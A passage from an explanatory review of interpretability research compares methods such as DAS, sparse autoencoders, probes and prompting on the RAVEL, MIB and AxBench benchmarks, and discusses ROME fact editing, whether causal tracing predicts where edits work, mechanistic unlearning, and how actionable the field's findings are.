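| Individual neurons, chosen by swaps | 52.2 | 49.8 |
| DAS | 56.5 | 57.3 |
| DAS, also trained to preserve other attributes | 60.1 | 65.6 |

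The table lacks a baseline for leaving the model unchanged. That baseline would have a Cause score of about 0 and an Iso score of about 100, because the tests use prompts that the model already answers correctly. Its average would be about 50. The sparse autoencoder and the probe did no better than this, and only the two versions of DAS were clearly useful by that standard.

Some attributes were hard to separate with any method. Changing a city's country tended to change its language too, and latitude and longitude changed together. Huang and colleagues found the same difficult pairs with all five supervised methods. This suggests that the model itself ties these attributes together.

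### Circuits and carried ones

*MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), set up two separate contests. The models were GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B. The tasks were completing sentences with the right name, arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and school science questions.

The first contest is to find circuits. As in the test of Matryoshka attribution, only the top-ranked parts of the model keep their own activations. If m measures how strongly the output favours the right answer, the circuit's faithfulness is

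f = (m(circuit) − m(empty circuit)) / (m(full model) − m(empty circuit))

If m is 4 for the full model, 0 for the empty circuit and 6 for a circuit in between, then f is 1.5 for that circuit. One of the benchmark's two measures averages f over circuits of different sizes, so this circuit improves the score. The other averages the distance between f and 1, so the same circuit counts as an error of 0.5. The first measure is suited to finding components that help with the task, and the second to explaining what the model does.

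Attribution patching combined with integrated gradients did best overall. Surprisingly, it often beat the real interventions it approximates. On the name task, real interventions had an average distance of 0.02 in GPT-2 small but 0.49 in Qwen, compared with 0.03 and 0.02 for one version of the attribution method. Mueller and colleagues suggest two explanations. Testing connections one at a time may poorly predict what happens when many change together, and real interventions were so slow that the researchers ran them on fewer examples. The second explanation seems more likely, because attribution patching also scores connections one at a time.

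Eight new methods entered the circuit track of a competition on this benchmark. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports that combining several attribution methods and a learned pruning method raised the first measure on the name task from 2.30 to 2.43 for GPT-2 and from 1.63 to 1.88 for Qwen. Matryoshka attribution has since achieved the best score on this measure.

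The second contest is to find a variable of a high-level causal model, as in the swaps that test causal abstraction. For addition, the variable is the carried 1. If the base is 17 + 25 and the source is 30 + 47, copying the carry from the source should change the answer from 42 to 32, because the source's ones digits, 0 and 7, don't produce a carry.

In the table, the first number in each cell is the average interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) across layers, and the second is the accuracy at the best layer.

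| Method | Position of the right choice, Gemma-2 | Continent of a city, Gemma-2 | Carried one, Llama-3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 77 / 93 | 75 / 85 | 54 / 65 |
| Individual neurons | 63 / 84 | 66 / 71 | 47 / 58 |
| Principal components | 52 / 81 | 63 / 70 | 37 / 56 |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 51 / 65 | 64 / 72 | 38 / 55 |
| Whole vector | 44 / 77 | 48 / 62 | 35 / 45 |

DAS did best on all three variables, and sparse autoencoder features were generally no better than plain neurons. No method convincingly found the carry-the-one variable, and the results for Gemma-2 were at chance. The models may not use such a variable, or they may represent it in a way that linear directions can't capture.

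Arad and colleagues report that one team made significant gains in this contest with non-linear functions. Those gains need careful interpretation because a flexible enough alignment can do the computation itself rather than find it in the model. This can happen even on the organisers' private test data.

### Competing with a prompt

These benchmarks compare interpretability methods only with each other. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) added prompting and fine-tuning, the methods a developer would normally use, to the comparison. It tested 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, on Gemma-2 models with two and nine billion parameters.

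In the detection test, a method has to tell whether a text contains the concept. Some of the texts without it use a related word in a different sense. In the steering test, the model has to answer an ordinary instruction while working the concept into its answer. Another language model gives the answer 0, 1 or 2 points each for including the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean:

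3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

An answer scored 2, 2 and 1 gets 1.5 overall, but one scored 2, 2 and 0 gets 0. A method therefore can't do well by making the model repeat "Golden Gate Bridge".

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoReFT | – | 0.741 |
| LoRA | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference between class averages | 0.942 | 0.239 |
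| Sparse autoencoder | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Sparse autoencoder, features chosen with labelled data | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | – |
| Integrated gradients | 0.426 | – |

The linear probe was among the best methods at detection but among the worst at steering. Similarly, using labelled data to choose the sparse autoencoder's features raised its detection score from 0.695 to 0.917 but didn't improve its steering. ReFT-r1, a new method, did better because it trains a single direction for both detection and steering.

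The detection scores are less impressive than they look, because a classifier that only counted words, without using the model's activations, scored 0.914. Most of the task can therefore be done by recognising vocabulary.

Prompting also gained the most from a larger model. Its steering score rose from about 0.7 on the smaller Gemma to 1.07 on the larger one, while ReFT-r1's best score stayed at 0.63. Two models are too few to establish a trend, but developers using more capable models have reason to try prompting first.

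Sparse autoencoders may deserve a better score than this. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argue in *Steering LLMs?* that the original test used poor labels for the features. They relabelled features by matching them to tags users had given to posts on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. With the new labels, steering came close to the published LoRA score but still trailed prompting.

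However, the two scores come from different concepts, and Jørgensen and Hansen kept only the 50 best matches among features that had already passed a test meant to predict how well they steer. Their results show that some sparse autoencoder features steer well, but a developer with a particular concept in mind may not find one for that concept.

### Why the rankings differ

A method tends to score best when it is trained on what the benchmark measures. DAS adjusts its direction until swaps produce the right output, and CausalGym, RAVEL and the second contest in MIB all score the outputs of swaps. Mueller and colleagues therefore call DAS's success unsurprising and treat DAS as an upper reference point for methods without such supervision. In RAVEL, training DAS to preserve other attributes improved its score because half of the score measures whether those attributes are preserved.

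Probes do well at detection because they learn to separate examples with a concept from examples without it. That doesn't make them good at steering, as was also the case with the truthfulness directions in LLaMA. Prompting has an advantage in steering because Gemma's developers had already trained the models to follow instructions.

The rankings are still meaningful. DAS had to work on new examples, and a developer who wants to steer a model has no reason to care that prompting had an advantage. But a researcher can't choose a method by its average rank across benchmarks. A probe is a good choice for a monitor and DAS for testing a causal hypothesis, but these results don't help much in deciding how to improve a model.

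The causal benchmarks also leave out the cases a developer would most want to fix. MIB's second contest excludes every example the model gets wrong, and RAVEL generally does the same. Excluding errors makes sense for explaining how a model succeeds, but it means a method could get a perfect score without helping anyone find or correct mistakes.

### Where GPT keeps the Space Needle

The most direct tests of whether finding a cause helps improve a model involve factual knowledge. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) looked for where a model stores a fact, then edited the model's weights there.

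They located facts with causal tracing. For example, a model completes the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle". The researcher runs the prompt normally and records every activation, then runs it again with noise added to the vectors for "The Space Needle", so the model no longer gives the right answer. The researcher repeats the noisy run many times, each time restoring one activation to its recorded value. If the noise reduces the probability of "Seattle" from 80% to 10% and restoring an activation raises it to 40%, that activation has an effect of 30 percentage points.

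The effects of the feed-forward layers were strongest in the middle of the model, at the last token of the subject. Meng and colleagues concluded that these layers look up facts about the subject. Their editing method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), treats one of the weight matrices there as a table. The matrix W turns a key k, which stands for the subject, into a value Wk, which carries facts about it. To make the model say that the Space Needle is in Paris, ROME finds a value v* that produces this answer and changes the matrix to

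W′ = W + (v* − Wk*) × (C⁻¹k*)ᵀ / (k*ᵀC⁻¹k*)

Here k* is the key for the Space Needle, and C measures which keys are common in ordinary text. Multiplying W′ by k* gives exactly v*, and C helps keep the values for common keys close to what they were.

Suppose C is the identity matrix, W = (2, 7) and k* = (1, 0). The value for k* is 2, and we want to change it to 5. ROME changes W to (5, 7). A key of (0, 1) still gives 7, because it is orthogonal to k*. But a key of (0.6, 0.8) now gives 8.6 instead of 6.8, so an edit to one subject can also affect similar ones.

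ROME successfully changed the facts a model stated, even when the researchers rephrased the prompt. This looked like a good example of causal analysis leading to a useful edit.

### An edit can work in the wrong place

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether locating a fact tells you where to edit it in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*. If causal tracing shows where a model stores a fact, edits should work best at the layers with the strongest tracing effects. They compared tracing effects with editing success for many facts and layers in GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters.

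Tracing a particular fact gave almost no help in predicting which layer was best to edit, beyond what a researcher could learn by trying edits at each layer. Edits often worked well at layers where tracing had found little effect.

Causal tracing may measure something different from what determines whether an edit works. Tracing measures which activations carry the fact when the model runs normally. An edit works if changing some weights can produce a new answer, and those weights don't have to be the ones that produced the old answer. Hase and colleagues therefore tried other editing goals, such as erasing or strengthening a fact. Tracing helped predict success for one of these goals, but the choice of layer was a far better predictor.

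The addition network shows why this can happen. On the input 1, 3, 5, raising L3 from 4 to 9 changes the output to 14. Raising L1, which holds the last number, from 5 to 10 also changes the output to 14, although L1 plays no part in the partial sum.

A successful edit is therefore weak evidence about where a model stores something, as Wang and Veitch (2024) argued in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*. They re-examined inference-time intervention, which had made models more truthful by editing selected attention heads. They used techniques from preference training to search for the best possible edit at a given set of heads, and found that the best edits at randomly chosen heads could work as well as training the whole model.

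A successful edit is stronger evidence that we have found the right location if the same edit would rarely succeed elsewhere. Suppose an edit always succeeds at the right location and also succeeds at 90% of wrong locations. Seeing it succeed then raises the odds that we have found the right location by a factor of only 1/0.9, or about 1.1. If it would succeed at only 5% of wrong locations, the factor is 20.

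This objection is strongest against edits that researchers have optimised to produce the desired behaviour. A swap test is harder to pass by luck when the high-level model predicts a different output for every pair of inputs and nobody has tuned the swap to match them. Raising L1 by 5 gives the right answer for one pair, but copying L1 from the source fails on most pairs. DAS falls in between because it uses swaps but optimises the direction, so its selectivity matters.

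### Removing a fact so that it stays removed

Hase and colleagues judged edits mainly by whether the model's answers changed. Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, had the more demanding aim of removing or replacing a fact so that people couldn't recover the old one by asking in a different format or retraining the model a little.

Guo and colleagues compared two ways of deciding which components to train. The first, which includes causal tracing, picks the components with the largest effects on the output. The second starts from the hypothesis that some layers look up facts about a subject, such as an athlete's sport, and add them to the subject's vector, from which later components extract the fact that answers the question. For the second method, they trained only the components responsible for the lookup.

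They tested this on facts about athletes and on CounterFact, the dataset Meng and colleagues built for ROME, using several models. Compared with the alternatives, training the lookup components made the edits more robust to changes in question format, made the old facts harder to relearn, and caused fewer side effects.

The location of the edit could matter here. Suppose the lookup adds 3 points to the score for "basketball". A developer could train a later layer to subtract 5 points whenever someone asks which sport the athlete plays. The model would give a different answer, so the edit would count as a success. But the lookup would still add its 3 points, and the later layer might not subtract anything when the question is multiple-choice, so the model would answer "basketball" again. A little retraining could also undo the subtraction. If the developer instead removed the 3 points at the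 lookup, later layers would have nothing left to recover.

This partly answers Hase and colleagues. Knowing the mechanism can help make an edit last, even if it makes little difference to whether the model's immediate answer changes. But the result doesn't support using causal tracing to decide where to edit, because edits at locations chosen by their effect on the output were less robust. The more robust edits relied on a more specific hypothesis about what the intermediate steps do, which is closer to the approach of causal abstraction.

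Forming that hypothesis also took a lot of prior research. Factual recall is one of the most studied behaviours in language models, and a developer who wanted to remove a less studied ability might not know which components to train.

### How much of this has been useful?

Orgad and colleagues call interpretability research "actionable" if its findings lead someone to take an action with a goal outside interpretability. They judge research by how precisely it specifies the action and how well it tests whether the action works. An early finding that feed-forward layers behave like tables of keys and values scores low on both, even though it later inspired editing methods such as ROME.

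For actions that change a model's output, they propose four criteria. The benchmarks and editing studies meet them to different degrees:

| Criterion | What to check | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Usefulness compared with standard methods | Does it beat prompting or fine-tuning? | Prompting beat every steering method in AxBench on average |
| Faithfulness to the mechanism | Do interventions on the identified parts have the predicted effects? | DAS did well on several variables in MIB, but not on the carried one |
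| Generalisation | Does the finding hold for other inputs, random seeds, architectures and model sizes? | Guo and colleagues found more robust edits in several models |
| Specificity | Does unrelated behaviour stay the same? | The best method in RAVEL scored 60 to 66, where doing nothing would score about 50 |

Orgad and colleagues do credit interpretability research with inspiring representation fine-tuning and influencing the architecture of Mamba, an alternative to the transformer. Researchers had found attention heads in transformers that continue a repeated pattern by looking up what followed it before. Earlier alternatives to the transformer lacked such a mechanism, and Mamba's design addressed this. Mamba is a more direct example of analysis shaping an architecture than the Dual-Stream Transformer, but the origin of a design idea doesn't show how much the model's performance depends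 on it.

They acknowledge that such successes are a relatively small part of the literature, and that many lines of research lack decisive evidence that they beat the alternatives. They blame this partly on incentives, since researchers can publish a new method without showing that it has a use. Even at a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability, 21.8% of submissions had at least one reviewer who described the work as insufficiently actionable.

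Some researchers reject usefulness as the main standard. David Bau, one of ROME's creators, defends curiosity-driven research because nobody can predict which findings will matter later. Orgad and colleagues agree that exploratory work has value, but they want researchers to keep track of what it makes possible.

Most of these methods need access to a model's weights and activations, so outside researchers can't apply them to the many leading models whose developers keep the weights private.
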